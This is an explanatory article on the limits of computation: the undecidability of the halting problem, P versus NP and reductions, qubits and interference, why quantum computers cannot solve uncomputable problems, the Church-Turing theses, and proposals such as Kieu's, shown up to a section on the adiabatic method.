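# The limits of computation: undecidable problems, quantum computers and P versus NP

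## Background: Turing machines, running time and qubits

The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. Its two main questions are whether any procedure solves a given problem and, if one does, whether it finishes in a feasible amount of time.

A problem can be solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. For example, a truth table shows whether a formula of simple logic is true in every case by listing every combination of true and false for its variables and evaluating the formula on each row. This method always works, but each extra variable doubles the number of rows, and no computer could finish the table for a few hundred variables. Other problems can't be solved by any method, however much time is available. Quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum mechanics,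 could change how long some problems take to solve, but they don't change which problems are solvable.

### Turing machines and undecidable problems

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by rote. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to describe exactly what such a clerk could do. Logicians call the clerk's procedure an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for it. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce its result in a finite number of steps, be possible for a person to carry out with paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity from that person.

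Turing replaced the clerk with the Turing machine, which has a finite program and an unlimited tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At each step, the machine reads one square, and its program uses that symbol and the machine's current internal state to determine what to write, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. Readers new to the model lose little by thinking of a program in C or Python, as de Wolf (2019) advises in *Quantum Computing*, provided that the computer running it never runs out of memory.

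Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then imitates it. This is the idea behind the stored-program computer. Programs can therefore serve as input to other programs, so one can try to write a program that answers questions about other programs.

An undecidable problem is a yes-or-no problem that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. No Turing machine solves it (the next section gives the proof). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the halting problem originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though people usually credit it to Turing. In 1936 Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the search for a method that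 decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called it the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed independently that no such method exists.

The words "on every input" in the definition matter. Many programs obviously stop or obviously loop forever, and for any finite list of programs a correct table of answers exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. But no single algorithm can be right about all programs. A "yes" answer is also easier to confirm than a "no". Running a program until it stops confirms a "yes", but a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

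Most yes-or-no problems are undecidable, because there are far more problems than programs. All programs can be put in a single numbered list. A yes-or-no problem amounts to an endless sequence of yeses and noes, one for each possible input, and Georg Cantor's work of 1874 implies that no list can hold all such sequences. This counting argument doesn't show whether any problem of interest is undecidable, which is why the proofs that the halting problem and the *Entscheidungsproblem* are undecidable were news.

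### Running time, P and NP

For solvable problems, theorists measure running time by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. They normally take the worst case, the largest number of steps over all inputs of that length. Polynomial time means a bound such as n² or n³, while exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

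The line between the two is a rough guide to feasibility, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless in practice. But the line is stable. A polynomial-time program remains polynomial if it calls another polynomial-time program a polynomial number of times on inputs of polynomial length. It also remains polynomial when moved from one ordinary kind of computer to another.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the input length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time when a solution is supplied. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not for "not polynomial".) A formula shows the difference. De Wolf uses this one, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

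(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ ¬x₅)

Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in a clause is a literal. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. 3-SAT is the version in which each clause has at most three literals. Suppose x₁, x₄ and x₅ are true and x₂ and x₃ are false. Checking this assignment takes one pass through the formula. The first clause is true because of x₁, the second because of x₅, the third because of ¬x₂ and the last because of x₄. A formula with a thousand clauses would take a thousand such checks.

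Finding a satisfying assignment is a different problem from checking one. Five variables allow 2⁵ = 32 assignments, and 17 of them satisfy this formula, so a couple of guesses will probably find one. But the number of assignments doubles with each added variable, and a larger formula may have only one satisfying assignment or none. Showing that a formula has none can also be difficult. It is easy for the eight different clauses that can be written on the same three variables, because each clause rules out a different one of the eight possible assignments. But nobody knows a short certificate that works for unsatisfiable formulas in general, and the definition of NP doesn't require one.

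Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the supplied solution and solve the problem from scratch. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

### Reductions and oracles

Reductions connect the problems in NP. A reduction is a translation, computable in polynomial time, that turns every input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT can encode the problem of colouring the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points share a colour. The formula has three variables for each point, one per colour. For each point, a clause requires at least one of its colour variables to be true. For each link and each colour, a clause forbids both ends from having that colour. A network with 50 points and 100 links becomes a formula with 50 + 300 = 350 clauses,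 and the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the network has a colouring. Any fast algorithm for 3-SAT therefore gives a fast algorithm for colouring.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated to it in polynomial time. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that SAT is NP-complete. 3-SAT is too, but the version with at most two literals per clause is in P. Graph colouring and the yes-or-no versions of the travelling salesman problem and integer programming are also NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP inside P, so if P and NP differ, no NP-complete problem has such an algorithm.

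The usual mistake is to get the direction of the translation wrong. The colouring example shows that colouring is no harder than 3-SAT. Proving that colouring is NP-complete requires a translation the other way, from a known NP-complete problem into colouring.

Many results, especially quantum ones, concern an oracle, or black box, which is a subroutine that answers each query in one step and whose inner workings the algorithm cannot inspect. If a black box holds N bits and reveals one bit per query, a classical algorithm may need N queries to learn whether any bit is a 1. This can be proved because the algorithm's only information about the bits is the answers to its queries. An algorithm given a formula, by contrast, can read the clauses and may exploit some pattern in them. For this reason, De Wolf cautions that an exponential gap between quantum and classical algorithms in the black-box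 setting does not by itself establish such a gap for ordinary problems.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

A classical bit is 0 or 1. The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, is described by two numbers, an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Physicists call a state that combines several strings a superposition. Measuring the qubits returns one string but does not reveal the amplitudes. The probability of each string is the squared size of its amplitude, and these squares always add up to 1. The measurement leaves the qubits in the state for the observed string, in which all other amplitudes are 0.

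Like the state of n qubits, a set of n coin tosses takes about 2ⁿ numbers to describe. Aaronson (2004) explains the difference in *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*: probabilities are never negative, but amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel each other. This cancelling and the corresponding reinforcement are called interference.

The Hadamard gate, a basic operation on one qubit, turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and turns 1 into the same superposition with a minus sign on the 1. Applying the gate to both qubits of the state 01 gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 the amplitudes +½, −½, +½ and −½. Each amplitude squared is ¼, so a measurement at this point would give each string with probability ¼, as with two fair coins.

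Now apply the gate to both qubits again, without measuring. Each of the four strings contributes to each final string, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus:

| Final string | From 00 | From 01 | From 10 | From 11 | Final amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +¼ | −¼ | +¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 01 | +¼ | +¼ | +¼ | +¼ | 1 |
| 10 | +¼ | −¼ | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |
| 11 | +¼ | +¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |

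Three of the four outcomes have cancelled, so a measurement returns 01 with certainty. A second round of coin tosses could not undo the first in this way. The result depends on the minus signs, which an earlier measurement would not have detected.

A quantum circuit can take a superposition of all 32 assignments to the formula above and, in a single run, attach the formula's truth value to each. With 100 variables, it would do the same for 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Popular accounts often describe this as trying all answers at once, but a measurement returns only one assignment, chosen at random, with its truth value. For the small formula, this assignment is satisfying with probability 17/32, the same as for a blind guess. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. One cannot copy the state first and measure the copies, because quantum mechanics permits no operation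 that copies an unknown state.

A useful quantum algorithm must therefore make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up before the measurement. Peter Shor's algorithm for factoring whole numbers and Lov Grover's algorithm for searching both do this, but their speedups differ greatly. A later section describes both.

### The classes BQP and PSPACE

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third. The threshold of one third is arbitrary, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can reduce the error probability to any ε > 0, and the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

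The formal definition uses a separate quantum circuit for each input length. As de Wolf explains, an ordinary Turing machine must be able to describe each circuit efficiently. Without this condition, the nth circuit could contain the answer to whether the nth Turing machine halts, and the circuits would then "solve" an undecidable problem using information that no algorithm could supply.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, whatever the time. It is generous, because a machine can wipe its memory and use it again. A program that tests every assignment to a formula one after another may run for longer than the age of the universe, but at any moment it needs room for only one assignment. NP therefore lies inside PSPACE. The quantum class lies there too:

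P ⊆ BQP ⊆ PSPACE

The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. So a quantum computer can efficiently solve any problem that a classical one can, and a classical computer with modest memory and enough time can solve any problem that a quantum computer solves efficiently. Most researchers believe that both inclusions are strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one does not, but nobody has proved this for either. How BQP relates to NP is also open, and perhaps neither class contains the other.

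### Three Church-Turing theses

Three different claims go by the name of Church and Turing, and arguments about quantum computers often slide from one to another.

The original Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised human clerk could compute by an effective method. Turing argued mainly from the clerk's limitations. The clerk sees a bounded number of symbols at a time, shifts attention by a bounded distance, alters one symbol in a simple operation, has finitely many states of mind, and acts only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. A Turing machine can imitate anyone who works within these constraints. Further evidence is that Church, Turing and others started from very different definitions and arrived at the same class of functions. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved mathematically. Copeland and Shagrir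 (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, agree, though they regard the historical arguments as more than sufficient to establish it.

None of those arguments covers machines in general. A parallel device can change any number of symbols at once, and an analysis of clerks does not rule out a physical process that no clerk could follow. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the much bolder claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish a modest version about computing devices, roughly the one stated here, from stronger versions about simulating every physical system and predicting every aspect of its behaviour. They consider all of these versions unsettled, but know of no evidence that the actual universe violates even the strongest.

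The extended Church-Turing thesis adds that a classical computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Some authors let the classical computer make random choices, but most researchers expect that this doesn't change which problems it can solve in polynomial time. If the thesis is true, P is the limit of efficient computation for every device anyone could ever build.

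Quantum computing challenges only the extended thesis. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and no known classical algorithm does so. The original thesis is unaffected, since it concerns what a clerk can compute with pencil and paper. Quantum computing doesn't threaten the physical thesis either, because a classical computer can calculate the amplitudes of any quantum circuit, though slowly, and so reproduce its output probabilities. This follows from the inclusion of BQP in PSPACE.

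This challenges the extended thesis, but whether it refutes it is disputed. A fast classical factoring algorithm might exist, since nobody has proved otherwise. Copeland and Shagrir also report that some computer scientists doubt that the quantum computer in Shor's argument is a physically reasonable machine. Existing hardware has not yet settled the question. In the August 2026 revision of his notes, de Wolf puts the most advanced devices at 100 to 200 qubits and describes the step to thousands or millions as an enormous task.

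### What a Lean check certifies

Some recent proofs about these questions come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. A successful check certifies that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. This is a strong guarantee against the gaps and slips that human referees miss, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. But it does not certify that the formal statement means what the accompanying paper claims, a limit also noted in Lean's reference manual. For example, if a file defines "polynomial time" so that the polynomial may differ from one input to the next, every algorithm that always stops qualifies, and every decidable problem is in "P". Lean will then accept a short, valid proof that "P" contains NP, which has no bearing on P versus NP. A human expert has to read the definitions to catch this. The axioms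 need reading too, because a false one undermines every proof that relies on it, and Lean records which axioms each proof uses. Faults in the software are a smaller worry, which a second, independent checker can reduce; Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention one called Nanoda. According to the same page, how far to go in validating a proof depends on whether its author is oneself, someone trusted or someone who may be trying to deceive.

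## The case that no quantum computer can go beyond the Turing machine

No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, and a Turing machine with enough time can reproduce the results of any quantum computation. Both facts have short proofs. Together they imply that no quantum computer can solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine could then solve it by simulating the quantum computer. It is less clear whether the quantum computers in these proofs capture everything that quantum physics allows.

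### Why the halting problem is undecidable

Suppose someone claims to have written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always stops. It outputs "halts" if p stops on x, and "loops" if p runs forever on x. Anyone who has H can build another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Make a second copy of p.
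2. Run H with one copy as the program and the other as the input. The output is H's verdict on what p does when it receives its own text.
3. If the verdict is "halts", go into an endless loop. If the verdict is "loops", stop.

Giving a program its own text as input is odd but legitimate. A program that counts the letters in a file can count the letters in its own source code.

D is also a program, so it has a text, which we can call d. When D runs on d, H has to decide in step 2 whether D stops on d. If H outputs "halts", D goes into its endless loop, and if H outputs "loops", D stops, so H is wrong in both cases. The argument assumes only that H always gives an answer, so every program proposed as a solution to the halting problem fails on at least one input.

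A crude candidate shows how this happens. Let H run p on x for a million steps, then output "halts" if p has stopped and "loops" if it hasn't. When D runs on d, H imitates D for a million steps. The imitated D spends all of them on its own copy of H and never gets to step 3, so H outputs "loops". The real D then stops. Raising the limit to a billion steps would correct this verdict, but it would also create a new H, and the D built from the new H defeats it in the same way. (Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what a program computes.)

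This proof doesn't yet rule out a quantum computer that solves the halting problem. D consists of H plus a copying step and a loop, so if H is an ordinary program, D is one too, and H has to be right about it. If H ran on a more powerful device, D would need that device as well, and there would be no contradiction if H only had to be right about ordinary programs. For example, a computer with an oracle for the halting problem can decide which ordinary programs halt, but not which programs that use the oracle halt. To extend the proof to quantum computers, one also has to show that they don't have this sort of extra power.

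### Simulating a quantum circuit by storing its amplitudes

The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes, and a gate is an arithmetic rule for changing the list. A person with enough paper could apply the rule by hand, so a Turing machine could apply it too.

Take two qubits that start as 00 and apply three gates. The first is a Hadamard gate on the left qubit. The next is a controlled-NOT, which flips the right qubit if the left one is 1. The last is another Hadamard gate on the left qubit. The amplitudes change like this, with 0.707 standing for 1/√2:

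| String | Start | After Hadamard | After controlled-NOT | After second Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | ½ |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | −½ |

The controlled-NOT only moves amplitudes from one row to another. A Hadamard gate on the left qubit combines rows that differ only in that qubit, pairing 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. In each pair, the new amplitudes are the sum and the difference of the old ones, divided by √2. Squaring the amplitudes in the last column gives each string a probability of ¼. To imitate a measurement, the classical computer picks a string at random with these probabilities.

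The same bookkeeping works for any number of qubits, but the list soon becomes very long. An amplitude stored at ordinary precision takes 16 bytes, 8 each for its real and imaginary parts. A list for 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. For 50 qubits, the list has about 10¹⁵ entries and takes about 18 petabytes. Simulating a circuit with 1,000 gates then requires roughly 10¹⁸ updates, or 36 years at a billion updates a second. For 100 qubits, the list would take 2 × 10³¹ bytes.

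A state of 300 qubits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Amplitudes begin to outnumber atoms at about 266 qubits. *Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) puts this point at 200 particles, which is too low, since 2²⁰⁰ is only about 10⁶⁰.

None of these numbers affects what is computable, because the list for any particular circuit is finite.

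### Saving memory by adding up paths

The classical computer can avoid storing the list if it is willing to take even longer. Add a fourth gate to the circuit above, a Hadamard on the right qubit, and ask for the final amplitude of the string 10. A path is a sequence of strings, one at the start and one after each gate, as if the qubits held a single definite string all along. Each step multiplies the path's amplitude by a factor that depends on the gate. Two paths lead to 10:

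- 00 → 00 → 00 → 10 → 10, with amplitude 0.707 × 1 × 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.354
- 00 → 10 → 11 → 11 → 10, with amplitude 0.707 × 1 × (−0.707) × 0.707 = −0.354

They add up to 0, so a measurement never returns 10. The full list of amplitudes would have given the same answer.

A program that works this way only needs to store the current path, its amplitude and a running total, and it erases each path before moving on to the next. For 50 qubits and 1,000 gates, a path is about a thousand strings of 50 bits, or some 6 kilobytes, compared with 18 petabytes for the list. But the program takes more time, because each Hadamard gate can double the number of paths. A circuit with 1,000 Hadamard gates may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰¹.

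This method proves that BQP ⊆ PSPACE. Given any problem in BQP and an input of length n, an ordinary machine first writes out the quantum circuit for inputs of that length, which has polynomially many qubits and gates. One qubit holds the answer. The machine goes through every final string in which this qubit is 1, finds the string's amplitude by adding up paths, squares its size and adds the result to a total. The final total is the probability that the quantum computer answers "yes". By the definition of BQP, this is at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, so the machine only has to compare the total with ½. It can reuse the same memory for every path and string, so it needs only polynomial memory.

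The numbers themselves must also fit in a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and Vazirani cite Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang, and Solovay and Yao, who showed that quantum computers need only the amplitudes 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and 1 in their basic operations. The amplitude of a path through m gates is then a whole number divided by 5ᵐ, so the machine can do the sums exactly with a few bits for each gate.

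Bernstein and Vazirani also state the tighter bound that BQP lies inside P^#P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time with an oracle that counts solutions to NP problems. Counting is enough because a final amplitude depends only on how many paths contribute each positive or negative amount. P^#P lies inside PSPACE, so if P were equal to PSPACE, BQP would equal P as well. A proof that quantum computers are faster, in the sense that some problem is in BQP but not in P, would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has done.

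### From a quantum halting-solver to a classical one

A circuit has a fixed number of gates, but a machine that solves the halting problem might need to run for an unpredictable time. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) describes a quantum Turing machine that allows for this. It has a finite processor and an unlimited tape of two-state cells. At each step, the processor interacts with a single cell according to a fixed, reversible rule. Observing the whole machine during a run would disturb the computation, so Deutsch reserved one bit of the processor that the program sets to 1 when it finishes and does not otherwise change. The user can check this bit from time to time. After any given number of steps, the machine has touched only finitely many cells, so a classical program can still calculate all the amplitudes.

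Now suppose that Q is a quantum machine that solves the halting problem. For every program p and input x, it eventually stops and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program C can then do this:

1. Calculate the probability that Q has stopped within t steps with the answer "halts", and the probability that it has stopped within t steps with the answer "loops". Start with t = 1.
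2. If either probability is above ½, output that answer and stop. Otherwise, increase t by 1 and repeat.

As t grows, the probability of the right answer climbs to at least 2/3, so at some point it passes 1/2. The probability of the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3. C therefore always stops with the right answer, which makes it a classical program that solves the halting problem. No such program exists, so Q doesn't exist either.

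C might take 10³⁰¹ times as long as Q, but the halting proof sets no limit on how long H may run. The argument also works for a less reliable Q, as long as the right answer always has a probability above ½. Deutsch likewise concluded that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as Turing machines do. It adds true randomness, correlations between measurements that no classical system can reproduce, and speed on some tasks.

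### Computable gates and rounding errors

C can calculate Q's probabilities only if it can calculate the amplitudes in Q's gates. Suppose that a gate turns 0 into a superposition in which the probability of measuring 1 is a number between 0 and 1, and the ith binary digit of this number is 1 exactly when the ith program halts. Applying the gate to fresh qubits and measuring them many times would give an estimate of the number, and the digits of the estimate would answer halting questions. A coin with the same bias would work just as well. Bernstein and Vazirani in fact raise the problem for ordinary probabilistic machines before they turn to quantum ones. They deal with it in both cases by allowing only amplitudes that an algorithm can calculate to n binary digits in time polynomial in n. (For the halting argument, it would be enough that an algorithm can calculate them at all.)

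The restriction is reasonable for a machine that somebody builds, since the builder would already have to know the halting answers to set the gate correctly. Even if such a gate existed in nature, reading the answers from it would be slow. Halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many trials, so reading k binary digits takes roughly 4ᵏ trials. Ten digits take about a million trials, and fifty take about 10³⁰.

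The simulation also has to work with rounded numbers, because 1/√2 has infinitely many digits. The rounding errors add up over a quantum computation, but they don't grow on their own as small errors do in a weather forecast. The list of amplitudes can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 2ⁿ dimensions. Its length is always 1, since the squares of the amplitudes add up to 1. A gate turns arrows without changing their length. If the first gate is slightly wrong, the result differs from the correct one by a small arrow of length ε, say. The next gate turns this error but leaves its length at ε. If each gate adds an error of at most ε, the total error is at most 2ε after two gates and Tε after T gates.

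For a circuit with a million gates, an error of at most 10⁻⁸ per gate therefore keeps the total error to at most 0.01. Bernstein and Vazirani show that the probabilities of the outcomes are then off by at most four times that total, or 0.04, which is too little to bring a probability of 2/3 below ½. An accuracy of 10⁻⁸ requires about 27 binary digits, and each doubling of the number of gates requires one more, so the number of digits grows with the logarithm of T.

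An early version of Bernstein and Vazirani's paper had a much weaker result, in which the number of digits grew as a polynomial in T. The computer scientist Richard Lipton pointed out to them that this wasn't good enough. An amplitude corresponds to something physical, such as the angle of a polarizer, and fixing an angle to k binary digits means setting it to one part in 2ᵏ. No laboratory could do that for a thousand digits. The logarithmic bound removes the worry that a quantum computer is an analogue device that gets its power from infinitely precise settings.

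The argument doesn't depend on the details of Deutsch's machine. Bernstein and Vazirani report a proof by Andrew Yao that quantum circuits and quantum Turing machines with several tapes can simulate the basic model, and be simulated by it, with at most a polynomial slowdown. They also built a universal quantum Turing machine that runs any other with only a polynomial slowdown, whereas Deutsch's could take exponentially longer. Its only quantum operation is a rotation of a single bit, and the rest is an ordinary Turing machine.

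### The no-cloning objection

The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses a program, D, that begins by copying its input. Unknown quantum states can't be copied, and *The Halting Problem and the Impossible Photocopier*, an online forum post, argues that the proof therefore doesn't apply to quantum computers. According to the post, most readers overlook the assumption that the input can be copied. The post doesn't claim that quantum computers can solve the halting problem.

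The proof does assume that copying is possible, and also that a program can loop forever. One reply to the post gives the primitive recursive functions as an example where the second assumption fails. In this large class of computations, every loop has a limit fixed before it starts, so every program halts. A program in the class can therefore correctly decide whether any program in the class halts by always answering yes. This leads to no contradiction, because no program in the class can loop forever as D does in step 3.

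But a quantum computer can copy a program, because the program's text is a string of ordinary bits. This includes quantum programs, since a quantum circuit can be written down as a list of gates. Quantum mechanics allows strings of definite 0s and 1s to be copied. The controlled-NOT gate in the worked example does this by leaving 00 unchanged and turning 10 into 11, so that the right qubit ends up equal to the left one. The gate fails to copy only superpositions. When the left qubit was in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the gate produced an amplitude of 0.707 for each of 00 and 11, whereas two independent copies would have had an amplitude of ½ for each of the four strings.

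The issue does not arise in the simulation argument, because D is built from C, which is a classical program. C works with a table of numbers, which it can copy any number of times, and never handles qubits.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. According to another reply to the post, an arbitrary unknown quantum state might carry information that no algorithm could produce. C can't calculate what a quantum computer would do with such a state, because nobody can give C the starting amplitudes. Deutsch's model allows such inputs, since he counted a continuum of superpositions as valid programs, but Bernstein and Vazirani's machines start from an ordinary string. A halting-solver that needs a special input state is much like one that needs a special gate. Something other than a computer would have to supply the state, since no computer, classical or quantum, could prepare it from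 a written description.

### Does quantum physics allow more than quantum computers?

All this concerns machines made of simple gates, but the basic rules of quantum theory allow more. They require only that a closed system changes by a unitary operation, meaning a reversible one that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Nielsen (1997), in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics*, pointed out that some unitary operations would solve the halting problem. One such operation takes a whole number i and a bit b and flips b exactly when the ith program halts. It only rearranges the possible states, and doing it twice undoes it, so it is unitary. No circuit of ordinary gates carries it out for every i, but the basic rules of quantum theory allow it. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, some other feature of physics must rule it out.

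Deutsch treated the Church-Turing thesis as an empirical claim and restated it as a physical principle, that a universal machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. In his view, the laws of physics seem to respect the limits of algorithms, though logic gives no reason why they should.

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, tried to derive the thesis from general assumptions about the physical world. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) restates his argument with five assumptions. It also shows that each assumption is needed by describing, for each one, an imaginary world that satisfies the other four and computes something no Turing machine can. In the table, a "cell" is a small cube of space.

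| Assumption | What it means | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous space | The same laws hold everywhere | The ith cell flips its bit exactly when program i halts |
| Homogeneous time | The same laws hold at every moment | At the ith step, a cell flips its bit exactly when program i halts |
| Bounded density of information | A finite region has finitely many possible states | A cell holds any whole number and applies an uncomputable function to it in one step |
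| Bounded speed of information | After some fixed time T, the state of a region depends only on what was within distance 1 of it | A bit next to a row of i ones flips exactly when program i halts |
| Quiescence | Everything outside a finite region starts out blank, and influence spreads only from regions that aren't blank | The starting state already contains the answers |

Given all five assumptions, the proof is simple. We can divide space into cubes with sides of length 1. Each cube has the same finite set of possible states, and its state after time T depends only on its current state and those of its 26 neighbours. A finite table can therefore list the next state for every combination. If each cube had just two possible states, the table would have 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million. The same table works everywhere and at all times, and only finitely many cubes aren't blank. A Turing machine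 that has the table and the starting state can therefore work out the state of the whole world after any number of steps.

Quantum physics breaks this proof in two places. First, a single qubit has infinitely many possible states, since its amplitudes can vary continuously. Second, the states of the parts no longer determine the state of the whole. In the worked example, the qubits had amplitudes of 0.707 for 00 and 11 after the controlled-NOT. Each qubit on its own then behaves like a fair coin, but unlike two unrelated coins, the two qubits always agree. A table that gives the next state of each cube separately would lose this link.

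Arrighi and Dowek repair the proof by changing the assumptions. They replace the requirement that a finite region have finitely many states with the requirement that a measurement of it have finitely many possible outcomes. They also restrict the amplitudes to rational numbers, possibly extended by a few irrational ones such as √2, so that the digits of an amplitude can't encode answers to the halting problem. The speed limit now applies to what measurements within a region can reveal. Finally, they assume that the world as a whole changes by a unitary operation. An earlier theorem by Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner shows that any unitary operation that respects the speed limit breaks up into local gates, each acting on one cell and its surroundings. One step of such a world is therefore a quantum circuit, and only finitely many of its gates act on anything that isn't blank. A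 Turing machine can simulate it by updating amplitudes as before.

This result explains what is wrong with Nielsen's operation. If the number i is spread over a long row of cells, whether the bit flips depends on distant cells, which breaks the speed limit. If a single cell can hold i, however large i is, that cell has infinitely many distinguishable states, which breaks the density limit.

The theorems show that a Turing machine can calculate the state of the world at any given time, but not that it can answer every question about the whole future, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear. Copeland and Shagrir make the same distinction for Turing machines themselves. Each step is easy to calculate, but whether the machine ever stops is undecidable. An undecidable question about a physical system is therefore not evidence that the system computes anything uncomputable.

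How much the theorems prove about our universe depends on their assumptions, and bounded density is the most doubtful one. Standard quantum theory violates it even for a single particle on a line, which has an infinite-dimensional state space. Arrighi and Dowek ask whether bounded density is compatible with modern physics, because dividing space into cells may make some directions special, while the laws of physics treat all directions alike. Deutsch, however, cites a result from black hole thermodynamics, which he treats as plausible but not certain, that the number of distinguishable states inside a closed surface is finite and depends on the surface's area. For a sphere with a radius of one metre, the limit is about e to the power of 10⁷⁰, which is enormous but finite, so it would be enough for Gandy's argument.

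The theorems also assume flat space and an ordinary flow of time, which general relativity doesn't guarantee. Each serious proposal for a physical process that computes the uncomputable violates one of the theorems' assumptions. Tien Kieu's quantum algorithm, for example, uses a system with infinitely many states, and other proposals rely on time travel or on the distorted time near a black hole.

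## The case that some physical process could compute the uncomputable

The simulation argument covers machines built from ordinary quantum gates, but it doesn't rule out some other physical process that could solve the halting problem. Srikanth's *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* treats the physical Church-Turing thesis as an empirical statement, as Deutsch does. By Srikanth's count, the thesis has passed 65 years of tests, but it could still be false.

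Some equations of physics also have solutions that no algorithm can calculate. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave whose starting shape an algorithm can compute to any accuracy. One unit of time later, however, the wave's height at a certain point is an uncomputable number. The example depends on infinitely fine detail in the starting wave, and Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the height becomes computable if the description of the starting wave includes its slope.

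Nielsen's halting operation has a simpler counterpart among quantum measurements. *Quantum information theory* describes a quantity with the value 1 on state number x if program x halts on input x, and 0 otherwise. An instrument could in principle measure it, unless there are limits to measurement that physicists have not yet identified. Srikanth prefers the view that there is a limit, and conjectures that each amplitude is specified by only a finite number of bits. This is a speculative explanation of why measurements have definite outcomes, and no experiment supports it.

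### Kieu's algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides whether any given Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this, and that a solver for his problem would also solve the halting problem. In 2001 Kieu proposed, in *Quantum Algorithms for the Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, that a quantum system could solve Hilbert's problem.

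His system has one oscillator, such as a mode of light, for each unknown in the equation. An oscillator can hold any number of quanta from 0 up, so its state can represent a whole number. The system's Hamiltonian, the operator that determines its possible energies and how it changes over time, is the square of the polynomial, with each unknown replaced by the number of quanta in its oscillator. For x² − 4 = 0, the energies for 0, 1, 2 and 3 quanta are 16, 9, 0 and 25. For x² − 2 = 0, they are 4, 1, 4 and 49. The lowest energy is 0 exactly when the equation has a solution (negative whole numbers need only a small adjustment). To test the equation, one puts the system into its ground state, the state of lowest energy, counts the quanta in each oscillator and substitutes those numbers into the equation.

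The difficulty is reaching the ground state. Kieu suggested the adiabatic method, which other researchers had devised for optimisation. It starts with a Hamiltonian H_I whose ground state is easy to prepare and changes it gradually into the desired one, H_P, over a time T:

H(t) = (1 − t/T) H_I + (t/T) H_P

If T is large enough, the system very probably ends in the ground state of H_P. Kieu estimates that the necessary T grows as 1/g², where g is the smallest gap between the two lowest energies along the way. If the gap is a thousand times smaller, T must be about a million times as long. Nobody can calculate the gap in advance for every equation.

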